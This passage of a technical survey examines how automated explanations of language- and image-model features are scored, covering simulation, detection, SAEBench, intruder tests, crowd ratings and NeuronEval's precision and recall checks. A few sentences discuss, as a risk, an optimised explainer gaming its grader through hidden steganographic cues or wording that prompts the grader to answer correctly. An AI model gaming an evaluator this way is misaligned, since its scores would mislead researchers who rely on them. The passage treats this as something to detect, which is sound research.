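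Parkhamchuk and Payne compared three sets of explanations for the same 27 features. Average detection scores ranged from 58.0% to 85.1% across the sets, while average embedding scores ranged only from 85.9% to 87.5%. Embedding scoring takes little compute and may identify explanations unrelated to the feature, which is one of the uses Paulo and colleagues propose for it. It is less suited to choosing between reasonable explanations.

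The surprisal score tests whether an explanation makes the activating texts easier to predict. A language model computes the probability of each text $t$ twice, once after the explanation $e$ and once after the filler description "Various unrelated sentences", written here as $e_0$. The rating of the text is

$$v(t) = \log p(t \mid e) - \log p(t \mid e_0)$$

Subtracting the second term matters because some texts are easy to predict under any description. If the explanation makes a text twice as probable as the filler does, the rating is $\log 2$, or about 0.69. The score is again the AUROC of the ratings. Paulo and colleagues think their version could be improved, because it correlates least with the other scores. They also propose intervention scoring, which concerns a feature's effect on the model's output.

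Another score, purity, reverses the usual roles by using the feature's activations to predict which texts match the explanation. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, the grader rates ordinary texts 0, 1 or 2 for how well they match. The researchers then rank the texts by activation and compute the average precision, which is 1 if every text that matches the explanation ranks above every text that does not. A low value means that the feature also activates strongly on other things.

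### How closely the scores agree

Paulo and colleagues computed five scores for 800 explanations of Gemma 2 9B features, using 100 activating and 100 inactive texts per feature. These are the rank correlations, which compare how two scores order the same explanations:

| | Fuzzing | Detection | Embedding | Surprisal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 0.75 | 0.44 | 0.28 | 0.15 |
| Fuzzing | | 0.73 | 0.41 | 0.30 |
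| Detection | | | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| Embedding | | | | 0.79 |

Fuzzing agrees well with simulation because both depend on finding the right tokens. Detection, embedding and surprisal depend on finding the right texts, and they agree better with one another than with simulation. At the extremes, simulation and surprisal rank the explanations almost independently, so keeping the best tenth by one score would discard many of the best tenth by the other.

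Weak simulators account for some of the disagreement. The simulation scores in the table come from Llama 3.1 70B. On a smaller set of 100 features, replacing it with Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised simulation's correlation with fuzzing from 0.69 to 0.75 and its correlation with detection from 0.31 to 0.38. Even with the better simulator, detection correlates too weakly with simulation to substitute for it.

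The correlations also depend on the details of each test. In 2024 EleutherAI reported a correlation of 0.61 between simulation and the average of detection and fuzzing. Detection and fuzzing did not correlate when the explainer had worked from randomly sampled activating texts. The later figure of 0.73 comes from a different subject model and a different version of fuzzing. In that version the wrong items are inactive texts, as in detection, which probably brings the two scores closer together.

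### Texts written to fit the explanation

A generative score uses new texts instead of stored ones. Singh, Hsu and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining black box text modules in natural language with language models*, use one in a method called SASC, short for "Summarize and Score". It works on anything that turns a text into a single number, so for a neuron or a feature they first have to combine the activations on the separate tokens, for instance by averaging them. The method has four steps:

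1. Run every three-word sequence in a collection of texts through the unit and keep the 50 with the highest activations.
2. Give a language model 30 of these, chosen at random, and have it write five candidate explanations.
3. For each candidate, have the model write 20 sentences, ten that fit the explanation and ten that do not.
4. Run the sentences through the unit and compare its average activation on the two groups.

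If $f$ is the unit's activation on a text, $T^+$ a text written to fit the explanation and $T^-$ an unrelated one, the score is

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[f(T^+)] - \mathbb{E}[f(T^-)]}{\sigma_f}$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ is the average and $\sigma_f$ is the standard deviation of the unit's activation over the original collection. If a unit averages 3.1 on the sentences that fit the explanation and 0.7 on the others, with a standard deviation of 1.5, the score is 1.6. SASC returns the candidate with the highest score.

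Dividing by the standard deviation puts units with different ranges on one scale, but their scores are still not fully comparable, because the highest possible score depends on how often a unit is active. For a unit that is either on (1) or off (0), the highest possible score is 2 if it is on for half of all texts (standard deviation 0.5) and 100 if it is on for one text in 10,000 (standard deviation 0.01). Sparse features are much closer to the second case, so an average over many features could come almost entirely from the rarest ones.

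Here the unit's own activations determine the score, not a grader's verdict. The language model only has to write suitable texts, and it can cover things too rare to appear in a stored sample. Because these texts are a sample of inputs that fit the explanation, they can be used to measure precision. They provide little information about recall, since an explanation that covers only some of the inputs that activate the unit can still get a high score.

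Singh and colleagues note that the method describes only the inputs that produce the strongest responses, and that it fails if the model cannot write text that fits the explanation. A low score can therefore mean that the explanation is wrong or that the sentences the model wrote are poor examples of it.

Later versions use simpler formulas. EleutherAI had a model write ten texts per explanation and counted how many activated the feature, which estimates precision directly. For a significant share of the explanations, the texts did not activate the feature. EleutherAI suggested that the model may have been a weak writer or that the explanations may have left out necessary context.

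*SAEExplainer* (2026) has a model write five texts that should activate the feature and five neutral ones. An explanation passes if the average activation is higher on the first five. The test is lenient for a sparse feature, because one faint activation among the first five is enough to pass if the neutral texts produce none.

### The SAEBench protocol

The yes-or-no test in SAEBench, a set of eight evaluations for sparse autoencoders, is a close relative of detection. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, had GPT-4o mini explain and grade 1,000 features per autoencoder, using activations from 2 million tokens. The test set for each feature has 14 sequences:

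- ten random sequences;
- two of the sequences with the feature's highest activations;
- two importance-weighted sequences, which the software draws at random from the remaining activations, with stronger activations more likely to be chosen.

In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025), each sequence is 21 tokens long and counts as active if the feature's activation on any token exceeds 1% of its highest recorded value. The explainer receives 15 other sequences with the active tokens marked. The grader then receives the explanation and the 14 unmarked test sequences, and lists the numbers of those it predicts are active, or answers "None". The score is the share of the 14 that it classifies correctly.

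Most features are so rare that none of the ten random sequences activates them. A grader that answers "None" is then right about those ten and wrong about the other four:

$$\frac{10}{14} \approx 71\%$$

An explanation that gives the grader no help can therefore score 71%, where balanced accuracy would give 50%. For such a feature, a score of 80% is only 30% of the way from 71% to 100%. Each verdict is worth about 7 percentage points, so individual scores are coarse. A grader scores 86% if it finds the two strongest sequences but misses the two importance-weighted ones, or if it finds all four but raises two false alarms.

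The floor is lower for features that activate more often, which matters when researchers compare autoencoders. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* scored 90 autoencoders with 16,384 features each, averaging from about 50 to 820 active features per token. With 50 active features per token, an average feature is active on 0.3% of tokens. If its activations were scattered independently, about 6% of random 21-token sequences would contain one, and answering "None" would be right 67% of the time. With 320 active features per token, 34% of random sequences would contain an activation. Answering "None" would then be right only 47% of the time, and listing all 14 sequences 53% of the time.

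Real activations cluster, and the 1% threshold removes the weakest ones, so the actual difference is probably smaller. Still, the study found that scores declined as the number of active features in the autoencoder rose. Some of that decline may come from the make-up of the test rather than the features.

Researchers were still using the protocol in 2026, often with the same grader. *DLM-Scope* (2026) used a version with GPT-4o mini to score features of Dream-7B, a diffusion language model. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (August 2026) also used the protocol with GPT-4o mini, and dropped features that had no activations left for the importance-weighted sequences after the strongest were set aside. An average score from such a study is hard to interpret without knowing how often the features were active on the random sequences.

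### The scores side by side

| Score | Level | What it tests | Usual number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Token | Whether the explanation predicts where and how strongly the unit activates | Correlation |
| Fuzzing | Token | Whether marked tokens fit the explanation when the unit is active on them, and not otherwise | Balanced accuracy |
| Detection | Text | Whether the explanation separates activating texts from inactive ones | Balanced accuracy, F1 or AUROC |
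| SAEBench | Text | The same, on 14 sequences | Plain accuracy, with a floor of 71% for rare features |
| Embedding | Text | Whether activating texts are closer in meaning to the explanation than inactive ones | AUROC |
| Surprisal | Text | Whether the explanation makes activating texts easier to predict | AUROC |
| Purity | Text | Whether the texts with the highest activations fit the explanation | Average precision |
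| Generative | Generated text | Whether texts written to fit the explanation activate the unit | Difference in average activation, or number of activating texts |

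## How far the scores agree with people and with known answers

Doshi-Velez and Kim wanted experiments with people to validate a substitute before researchers relied on it. For explanation scores, such experiments have addressed three different questions:

- Do people prefer explanations with higher scores?
- Does a model predict a unit's activations as a person would?
- When the right explanation is known, does the score pick it out?

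These questions can have different answers. For example, people may like an explanation that predicts activations badly, and a model and a person may make the same wrong predictions.

### Preferences

In 2023, Bills and colleagues had contractors write explanations of neurons, as a baseline for GPT-4, and evaluate explanations. Atkinson and Feucht report that people preferred the explanations with higher simulation scores. GPT-4 both wrote the explanations and simulated neurons from them, so the human evaluation was a check for steganography, in which an explanation might help GPT-4 predict activations in a way that no person could follow.

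The result suggests that, on average, people prefer explanations with higher scores. We can't tell from it how large a difference in score has to be before people notice it, or whether the explanation they prefer is correct. The simulators were also worse at the task than people, although larger simulators did better than smaller ones.

Comparisons between explanations written by people and by models have had mixed results. OpenAI's contractors did better than GPT-4, but a year later EleutherAI found that human and model explanations were similar. When Singh and colleagues applied SASC to features of BERT, an older language model, its explanations scored higher than human ones. That comparison used the same generative score that SASC uses to choose among its candidate explanations, which gives SASC an advantage over a person who writes only one.

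### Finding the intruder

Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, treat human evaluation as the gold standard and accept model graders only if their judgements correlate strongly with people's. Their test uses no explanations, so a poor explainer cannot cause a low score. A feature counts as interpretable if someone who has seen a few texts that activate it can recognise one that does not, even if nobody can put the pattern into words.

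The evaluator sees five texts of 32 tokens each. Four activate the feature, all within the same tenth of its range of activations. The fifth, the intruder, activates other features but not this one. Angle brackets mark the active tokens in the four texts and randomly chosen tokens in the intruder. The evaluator has to name the intruder, so guessing is right 20% of the time. A feature's score is the evaluator's accuracy, averaged over the tenths.

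Paulo and Belrose served as the human judges for 105 features from four layers of SmolLM2 135M, a small language model. They usually judged 10 to 20 sets of texts per feature, in random order. Their accuracy averaged 64% overall and 78% for the strongest activations. They scored above 80% on a third of the features and below 30% on one in seven.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged 50 sets for each of the same features, and its scores had a rank correlation of 0.83 with the human scores. The correlation was between 0.76 and 0.80 for three other capable models, but only 0.52 for Llama 3.1 8B, which had an accuracy of 27%. Agreement with people therefore depends heavily on the grader. People generally found the features easier than Claude did, which Paulo and Belrose find reassuring because it suggests that the model was not using patterns that people cannot see.

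Some of the remaining disagreement is chance. If a person is right 64% of the time and judges 15 sets, the standard error of the measured accuracy is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.64 \times 0.36}{15}} \approx 0.12$$

or 12 percentage points. The comparison between the two human raters is noisier still. It covers 40 features with three to five sets each, and the raters' scores correlated at 0.87. Claude's scores correlated at 0.86 with one rater's and 0.69 with the other's. With four sets, a score can only move in steps of 25 points, so the gap between those two figures may mean little.

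The correlation of 0.83 is higher than the agreement between people and models that Paulo and colleagues found for earlier scores. Some of the improvement may come from a better-matched comparison, because the people and models in their work were not doing exactly the same task.

Paulo and Belrose also compared the human intruder scores with scores that do use explanations. Detection, the score that Delphi's default run relies on, agreed least with people here, with a correlation of 0.48 compared with 0.77 for fuzzing. The difference is more likely to come from the test format than from the explanations, which both scores use. Fuzzing and the intruder test mark tokens, while detection shows plain text.

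A cheaper version of the test replaces the grader with a small embedding model. Let $q$ be the embedding of a text that activates the feature, and let $e_i^+$ and $e_i^-$ be the embeddings of $N$ other activating texts and $N$ inactive ones. The method computes

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{N}\left(\sum_i \cos(q, e_i^+) - \sum_i \cos(q, e_i^-)\right)$$

which is positive if the text is closer to its own group. It does the same for an inactive text with the groups swapped, and converts the results into an AUROC. These scores correlated at 0.78 with the human ones, but only after Paulo and Belrose had fine-tuned the embedding model on about 300 features with high fuzzing and detection scores. Without this training, the correlation was about 0.42.

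In a further experiment, all five texts activated the feature, but one came from a different tenth of the feature's activation range. If a feature only registered whether one concept was present, its weak and strong activations would look alike, and the odd text would be impossible to find. Llama 3.1 70B found the odd text 51% of the time when it was a weak activation among four of the strongest. When it was a strong activation among weak ones, accuracy fell to about 13%, worse than guessing. Paulo and Belrose conclude that most features vary by degree, have more than one meaning, or both. People who judge an explanation by the texts that activate a feature most strongly may therefore approve a description that does not fit its weaker activations.

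### People and a model on the same images

Simulation scoring needs tokens, which images do not have. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) cut each image into a grid of 16 patches and had a model describe each patch in words. Google's open model Gemma then wrote explanations and predicted activations from these descriptions, using top-and-random sampling as in OpenAI's procedure.

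To see whether people would do the job in a similar way, the study recruited 21 participants and kept 16, excluding five whose explanations were missing or very vague for both features. The features, one responding to branches and the other to water, came from an autoencoder trained on bird photographs. For each feature, participants saw five strongly activating images, with each patch labelled 0, 1 or 2 for its activation, and wrote what they thought the feature responded to. They then predicted the labels for ten more images. This took 25 minutes on average.

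Six of the 20 test images did not activate the feature, so no correlation can be calculated for them. On the other 14, Gemma's score for each image correlated with the participants' score at 0.62. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.13 to 0.87, so the true agreement could be anywhere from almost none to very close.

Each data point is an image, and the images belong to only two features. The study therefore offers some evidence that people and Gemma find the same images hard. But researchers use the score to rank features and explanations, and two features are too few to show whether people would rank them in the same order as the score does.

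Gemma also did better than the participants, scoring 0.66 against their average of 0.51 for branches and 0.88 against 0.63 for water. Most participants named the concept correctly but had trouble turning it into predictions. In 2023 the concern was that weak simulators would underrate good explanations. A simulator that is better than people may instead produce scores that overstate how much a person could do with the explanation.

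Chiaburu and colleagues compared 27 combinations of autoencoder, image model and dataset, and found no correlation between the simulation score and the monosemanticity score, which measures how similar the images that activate a feature are to one another. The monosemanticity score has its own validation study with people, so two measures can each have some human support and still differ on which autoencoder is more interpretable. The difference may be smaller elsewhere, since nearly all the monosemanticity scores in this comparison were below 0.1, whereas the original work on that score reported values up to about 0.6.

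### Human ratings are a proxy too

Crowd workers who rate an explanation usually see only the inputs with the highest activations and judge how well the explanation matches them. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, point out that this measures only recall, and only for the strongest activations. For the imaginary pet neuron, raters would see only dogs and cats, so they could not tell that "animal" is too broad.

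A fuller test would ask people whether the concept in the explanation is present in each image of a large collection. Researchers could then correlate the answers with the neuron's activations. In *Beyond Top Activations*, the final version of the same work, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2026) estimate that this would cost about $600 for one neuron and one explanation. A task with 15 images costs 6 cents including fees, or 0.4 cents per image, and rating 50,000 images with three raters each takes 150,000 ratings. For a few thousand neurons, the cost can reach $1 million. The researchers developed two methods to reduce it.

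**Choosing the images.** Let $\tilde a_i$ be the neuron's activation on image $i$, minus the average and divided by the standard deviation, and let $\tilde c_i$ be the answer about the concept, rescaled in the same way. The correlation over all $N$ images is the average of their products:

$$\rho = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \tilde a_i\,\tilde c_i$$

Random images have the same weakness as random texts because most concepts are rare. If 50 of the 50,000 images contain a concept, a random sample of 180 has an 84% chance of including none of them.

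Importance sampling draws informative images more often and then corrects for having done so. If $p(x)=1/N$ is the chance of drawing an image at random and $q(x)$ is the chance under the new scheme, the estimate from $n$ draws is

$$\hat\rho = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \frac{p(x_j)}{q(x_j)}\,\tilde a_j\,\tilde c_j$$

An image that the scheme draws 500 times as often as random sampling would counts for only one five-hundredth as much, so the oversampling does not inflate the result. The estimate varies least when $q$ is proportional to the size of $\tilde a\,\tilde c$. Nobody knows $\tilde c$ before the raters have answered, so the researchers use SigLIP's guess about whether the concept is present:

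$$q(x) = 0.8\,q_{\text{SigLIP}}(x) + 0.2\,p(x)$$

The second term gives every image some chance of selection, including those where SigLIP misses the concept. It also stops any one image from dominating the estimate, because the weight $p/q$ cannot exceed 5.

The method needs about a thirteenth as many images as random sampling for the same accuracy, but this reduction depends on how well SigLIP recognises the concept. The supplement to *Beyond Top Activations* breaks down the results of a simulation with 180 images per neuron. For concepts that SigLIP recognises almost perfectly, the average error in the correlation fell from 68% of its true value with random sampling to 9% with the method. For concepts that SigLIP can hardly recognise, which are the ones that most need human judgement, the error was 27% with either method.

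**Pooling the ratings.** Crowd workers were wrong about 23% of the time. With a concept present in 50 of 50,000 images, a single rater with that error rate would correctly mark about 38 images and wrongly mark about 11,500. Taking a majority vote among three raters helps, but it ignores how rare the concept is. The researchers use Bayes' rule instead. Let $\beta$ be the probability that an image contains the concept before anyone has rated it, and $\eta$ the error rate. If $k$ of $m$ raters say yes, the probability that the concept is present is

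$$\frac{\beta(1-\eta)^k\eta^{m-k}}{\beta(1-\eta)^k\eta^{m-k} + (1-\beta)\,\eta^k(1-\eta)^{m-k}}$$

With $\beta = 0.05$ and $\eta = 0.23$, two yes votes out of three give only a 15% probability that the concept is present, although a majority vote would count it as present. Three yes votes give 66%. These probabilities then replace the yes-or-no answers in the correlation.

Pooling cuts the number of ratings needed to about a third, and the two methods together reduce the cost about fortyfold. With 180 images and three raters, an explanation costs $2.16. The researchers expected estimates at this price to be off by 20% to 25% on average.

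### What the crowd study found

The full study covered 100 neurons in each of two image classifiers, ResNet-50 and ViT-B-16, with explanations from five methods. The best method, Linear Explanations, had an average correlation of only about 0.2. Two methods that use language models to write detailed descriptions, MAIA and Describe-and-Dissect, did no better than simpler ones. *Beyond Top Activations* attributes this partly to these methods' focus on the strongest activations, which makes the explanations too specific.

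The size of the winner's lead depends on how $\beta$ is set in the pooling step. One version uses 5% for every image. Another uses SigLIP's estimate for each image, so the result mixes human and model judgement. On ViT-B-16, Linear Explanations averaged 0.102 with the fixed value and the runner-up, CLIP-Dissect, averaged 0.093, a difference that could easily be chance. With SigLIP's estimates, the averages were 0.245 and 0.157, and the difference was statistically clear. However, the Linear Explanations in this comparison had been built with SigLIP's labels, so the same model was used both to produce the winning explanations and to score them.

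People who rate explanations without a model's help often disagree. Fleiss's kappa measures agreement between raters, with 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. It was 0.27 for the ResNet-50 explanations and 0.19 for the ViT-B-16 ones. In a smaller test on ten neurons with fairly unambiguous concepts, crowd workers reached 0.40 and three of the researchers reached 0.77. Careless answers explain some of the disagreement, but so do vague explanations, such as MAIA's "Undetermined Selectivity". Crowd workers also lack specialist knowledge, so their ratings may favour simple explanations over correct technical ones.

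Given this much noise, a small human study can be less accurate than the model alone. In the ten-neuron test, SigLIP alone was about as accurate as 800 human ratings per neuron. The supplement recommends using only the model below 100 ratings, both the model and people between 100 and 1,000, and only people above 1,000. These thresholds come from ImageNet categories, most of which SigLIP recognises well, so they are probably too favourable to the model for unusual concepts.

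The supplement also reports a rare test of whether better explanations help with a task. The researchers searched the explanations of ResNet-50's neurons for the closest match to a new category, such as a class from another image collection, and measured how well the matching neuron detected it. Linear Explanations did best on all three collections, which fits its first place in the crowd study. On scenes from Places365, however, it led CLIP-Dissect by only 0.727 to 0.726, and Describe-and-Dissect beat INVERT, which had a higher average in the crowd study.

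### Units with known answers

Another way to avoid noisy raters is to build units whose correct explanations are known in advance. Singh and colleagues did this for SASC, building one unit for each of a set of short descriptions such as "contains sarcasm". Each unit outputs the negative distance between the embedding of a text and the embedding of the unit's description, so it activates more strongly for texts closer in meaning to that description.

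SASC recovered 88% of the descriptions. It recovered about 67% when the researchers restricted the collection of texts or added a lot of noise to the unit's output. Atkinson and Feucht note that the texts came from the same dataset as the descriptions, which may have made the task easier. These units were also designed to have a correct short description, which a polysemantic neuron lacks. The 88% figure covers explaining and scoring together, so a failure could mean that no candidate was right or that the score picked the wrong one. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng isolate the scoring step by testing different scores on neurons with known concepts.

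FIND, a benchmark that Schwettmann, Shaham and colleagues released in 2023, covers more kinds of behaviour. It consists of functions on numbers and text, each with a known description, that are meant to resemble parts of trained networks. One explainer they tested was a language model that could run a function on inputs it chose, form a hypothesis and revise it. The models' descriptions captured the functions' overall behaviour but missed local details. A score based on typical inputs would hardly penalise these omissions.

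Some of the same researchers later built MAIA, which applies this kind of experimentation to image models. They tested it on synthetic neurons with known answers. Atkinson and Feucht report that human judges clearly preferred MAIA's explanations to those of MILAN, an older method, and slightly preferred them to explanations written by people. But MAIA was one of the weaker methods on real neurons in the crowd study above. Real neurons may have no clear answer, so success on synthetic ones does not guarantee success on them.

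### When explanations are optimised

People tend to optimise automated measures. *Measuring Per-unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (2024) presents this as a benefit, arguing that "what we can measure at scale, we can optimize". But most of the evidence that these measures agree with people comes from comparisons unlike those an optimiser makes.

Paulo and Belrose compared different features, some easy and some hard. Someone who optimises an explanation compares many candidates for the same feature. A score can do well at the first task and badly at the second. Imagine three explanations for each of two features:

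| Feature | Explanation | Score | Human rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | A | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Easy | B | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Easy | C | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| Hard | D | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| Hard | E | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Hard | F | 0.24 | 0.20 |

Across all six explanations, the score and people's ratings correlate at 0.99. But within each feature, ranking the explanations by score exactly reverses their ranking by rating, so the highest-scoring explanation is the one people like least.

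OpenAI's preference data are more relevant to optimising the score, since they concern explanations directly. But they come from GPT-4's ordinary output in 2023, most of which scored poorly. An explainer trained to raise the score might produce wording that is rare or absent in such a sample, such as long lists of trigger words or phrases that prompt the grader to answer correctly. This is the extremal effect that Manheim and Garrabrant describe, and it raises the concern about steganography again. People would have to rate the optimised explanations alongside lower-scoring ones for the same units to find out whether the score still tracks human judgement after optimisation.

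## Why explanations that are too broad or too narrow can score well

A score that agrees with people on average can still favour one kind of wrong explanation. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) describes a feature that activates on "stop" at the end of "don't stop" or "can't stop". The explanation "stop" gets a high simulation score even though it also covers "bus stop" and "stop the car", where the feature is inactive. EleutherAI discusses a version of this feature that activates after "don't" or "won't", and notes that an explanation mentioning only "don't" would be too narrow.

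Some invented numbers show how the ten-text test from 2023 handles these mistakes. Suppose that nine in ten uses of "stop" follow neither "don't" nor "won't", that the rest divide equally between the two, and that the feature is slightly more active after "don't". When activations and predictions are both rare and close to all-or-nothing, their correlation is roughly

$$r \approx \sqrt{\text{precision} \times \text{recall}}$$

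| Explanation | Precision | Recall | Correlation on ordinary text | Score on ten texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "stop" | 0.1 | 1 | 0.32 | 1 |
| "stop" after "don't" or "won't" | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| "stop" after "don't" | 1 | 0.5 | 0.71 | 1 |

The five top texts all contain "don't stop", because the feature is most active there, and the five random texts probably don't contain "stop". A simulator given any of the three explanations predicts an activation on the same five tokens, so all three score about 1. If one of the random texts mentions a bus stop, the score for "stop" falls only to 0.91.

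Narrow explanations are common because explainers also often see only the strongest activations. In EleutherAI's experiments, explanations written from the top examples were too narrow to capture the feature's behaviour across its whole range, while those written from an even sample of activations did better. For image models, *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* found that a neuron's 15 most strongly activating images account for only 0.26% of its total impact on average, and the top 100 for 1.5%. When the same few strong examples appear in the explainer's prompt and make up half of the test, little in the test can contradict a narrow explanation.

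### What five random texts can reveal

In top-and-random sampling, the random texts are supposed to expose explanations that are too broad. Huang and colleagues calculated how often they do. Their example is a neuron that activates only on "2000" but has the explanation "year 2000 and 2001", which gives a precision of 0.5 if the two years are equally common in the test. If a share $n$ of all texts contains "2001", the chance that at least one of five random texts contains it is

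$$1-(1-n)^5 \approx 5n$$

With $n = 0.1\%$, this is about 0.5%. In the other 99.5% of cases, the random texts give no sign of the mistake.

The calculation leaves out the five top texts, which may also contain false matches. Texts that mention 2000 are more likely than most to mention 2001, so the real test would reveal this mistake more often than the formula predicts. "Bus stop" is not especially likely to appear near "don't stop", so this second effect doesn't apply there.

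Larger samples help only gradually. With the 100 random texts that later detection tests used, the chance of including a false match is 9.5%, and reaching 50% takes about 700 texts. Even if a sample of 100 includes a false match, that one wrong verdict lowers the balanced accuracy by only half a percentage point. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* warns that the problem gets worse as autoencoders grow, because their features become sparser and more specific.

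### A test that looks for both mistakes

Huang and colleagues also built a test that does not depend on luck. They took a random sample of 300 of the roughly 1,700 GPT-2 XL neurons with simulation scores of at least 0.8, and tested each explanation in two ways:

- **Precision.** GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fit the explanation and put each one into a sentence. The researchers then checked whether the neuron activated on it.
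- **Recall.** The researchers searched a large collection of texts for passages that activated the neuron, and GPT-3.5 judged whether each one fitted the explanation.

They checked the resulting sentences by hand and found more than 95% of them valid. Most of the mistakes involved explanations about spelling, for which they used a simple program instead of GPT-3.5.

The explanations had an average precision of 0.64, recall of 0.50 and F1 score of 0.56. One neuron with the explanation "days of the week" activated on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", and also in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence. Another, supposedly for colour words, activated on "violet" but not on "magenta".

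These explanations were far from worthless, since randomly paired explanations and neurons had an average F1 of 0.00. The recall figure is also strict, because any activation above zero counts, however faint. But the neurons came from the top 0.6% by simulation score, and about a third of the inputs that fitted their explanations did not activate them. (Huang and colleagues also tested whether the neurons affect the model's output as the explanations suggest, and found little evidence that they do.)

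Within the sample, F1 and the simulation score had a correlation of −0.1. This suggests that above 0.8, where anyone choosing among high-scoring explanations is working, a higher simulation score doesn't indicate a better explanation. The score could still be informative across all neurons, because every neuron in the sample scored between 0.8 and 1, and correlations shrink when one of the quantities varies little. For example, if the two had a correlation of 0.6 across all neurons and both followed a normal distribution, their correlation within the top 0.6% by simulation score would be only about 0.2.

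### NeuronEval and its two checks

Huang and colleagues showed that one score misses both kinds of mistake. Oikarinen and colleagues asked which formulas can detect them. Their framework, NeuronEval, describes 19 existing evaluation methods in the same notation. For a set of $n$ inputs, let $a$ be the list of the unit's activations and $c$ a list of labels, with $c_i = 1$ if input $i$ fits the explanation and $c_i = 0$ if not. A score is a function $s(a,c)$. Methods differ in the formula for $s$, who or what supplies the labels, whether the inputs are whole texts or single tokens, and which inputs they use.

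For the imaginary pet neuron and its six pictures, the activations are $a = (1,1,1,0,0,0)$. The labels for "dog" are $(1,0,1,0,0,0)$ and the labels for "animal" are all 1. Neither precision nor recall alone singles out "pet", but intersection over union (IoU) does. IoU is the number of inputs that both activate the neuron and fit the explanation, divided by the number that do at least one of these. It is 1 for "pet", 0.67 for "dog", 0.5 for "animal" and 0.33 for "cat".

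Two checks turn this example into a general test. Both start from the labels of a correct explanation and damage them at random. The Missing Labels Test imitates an explanation that is too narrow by deleting about half of the positive labels:

$$c_i^- = \begin{cases} c_i & \text{with probability } 0.5\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The Extra Labels Test imitates one that is too broad by adding about as many positive labels as there already are. If $m$ of the $n$ labels are positive, then

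$$c_i^+ = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } c_i = 1\\ 1 & \text{with probability } \frac{m}{n-m} \text{ if } c_i = 0\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

When 50 of 50,000 inputs are labelled positive, each of the other 49,950 has a 0.1% chance of becoming positive, which adds about 50 false positive labels.

A usable formula should give the damaged labels a lower score. For each unit $k$ in a set $K$, Oikarinen and colleagues rescaled the scores to run from 0 to 1 and computed the change $\Delta s(k) = s(a_k, c^\pm) - s(a_k, c)$. They then counted the share of units for which the score fell by more than 0.001:

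$$\frac{1}{|K|}\sum_{k \in K} \mathbb{1}\left[\Delta s(k) < -0.001\right]$$

They ran both tests on real units in eight settings, six with image models and two with GPT-2 models, and on simulated units whose activations match a concept perfectly. A formula passes if this share is above 90% every time. For 12 of the 18 formulas, the table gives the average share for real units and the average fall in score for a simulated unit active on one input in 1,000.

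| Formula | Missing labels: units whose score fell | Extra labels: units whose score fell | Missing labels: fall for a rare unit | Extra labels: fall for a rare unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 99% | 0% | 0.50 | 0 |
| Precision | 46% | 100% | 0 | 0.50 |
| Accuracy | 24% | 70% | 0.0005 | 0.0010 |
| Balanced accuracy | 99% | 54% | 0.25 | 0.0005 |
| AUROC | 95% | 59% | 0.25 | 0.0008 |
| Difference in average activation | 60% | 99% | 0.0003 | 0.33 |
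| Correlation, top-and-random | 88% | 60% | 0.39 | 0.0002 |
| **Correlation** | 99% | 100% | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| **Cosine similarity** | 99% | 99% | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| **AUPRC** | 96% | 99% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| **F1** | 94% | 100% | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| **IoU** | 94% | 100% | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Only the five formulas in bold pass. Cosine similarity is like correlation but does not subtract the averages first. AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, averages the precision as the threshold for a positive prediction falls.

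Correlation passes the test when the inputs are the whole dataset but fails with top-and-random sampling, for which Oikarinen and colleagues used 25 inputs from the top 0.2% of activations and 25 random ones. With this sampling, doubling the number of positive labels lowered the correlation on the GPT-2 XL units only 51% of the time, which is close to chance. They think this explains why Huang and colleagues found low F1 scores for explanations with very high simulation scores.

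When a real explanation is too broad, its errors are related. "Animal" is wrong about bears and monkeys rather than a random selection of pictures. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore repeated the tests on an ImageNet classifier, using broader and narrower categories from WordNet, a dictionary that arranges words by meaning. The same five formulas passed. Top-and-random correlation gave the broader category a lower score 70% of the time, up from 47%, but still failed.

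### Why rare activation causes most of the failures

Most of the formulas that fail do so only for units that are rarely active. When a simulated unit was active on half of the inputs, adding extra labels lowered the average score under every formula except recall and two rank-based or inverted variants. The scores from those two variants barely changed. This drop shrinks for rarer units because the inactive inputs outnumber the mistakes.

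Balanced accuracy shows how this happens. Suppose a unit is active on a share $\gamma$ of all inputs and an explanation covers twice as many inputs as it should. All the active inputs still have a positive label. The false labels also make up a share $\gamma$ of all inputs, so the share of inactive inputs with a negative label falls by $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, and balanced accuracy falls by half of that:

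$$\frac{\gamma}{2(1-\gamma)}$$

The fall is 0.5 for $\gamma = 0.5$ and 0.0005 for $\gamma = 0.001$. Precision falls from 1 to 0.5 in both cases because, like F1 and IoU, it does not count the inactive inputs that the explanation correctly leaves out.

Sparse autoencoders are trained to produce rarely active features, and the usual detection scores are balanced accuracies or AUROCs. For such features, these scores can reveal that an explanation is too narrow, but they barely fall when an explanation is twice as broad as it should be.

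Switching to F1 does not solve the problem if the sample stays the same. Suppose the "stop" feature is active in one text in 10,000 and the word appears in ten in 10,000. A test with 100 activating and 100 random inactive texts will contain an average of 0.09 false matches, so the explanation "stop" will probably have a precision, recall and F1 of 1. Across all texts, its precision is 0.1 and its F1 is 0.18. F1 on a balanced sample is therefore not the same measure as the F1 that passes the two tests.

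In principle, a researcher can correct for the sampling. If the explanation has recall $R$ and wrongly covers a share $f$ of the inactive texts, then its precision across all texts is

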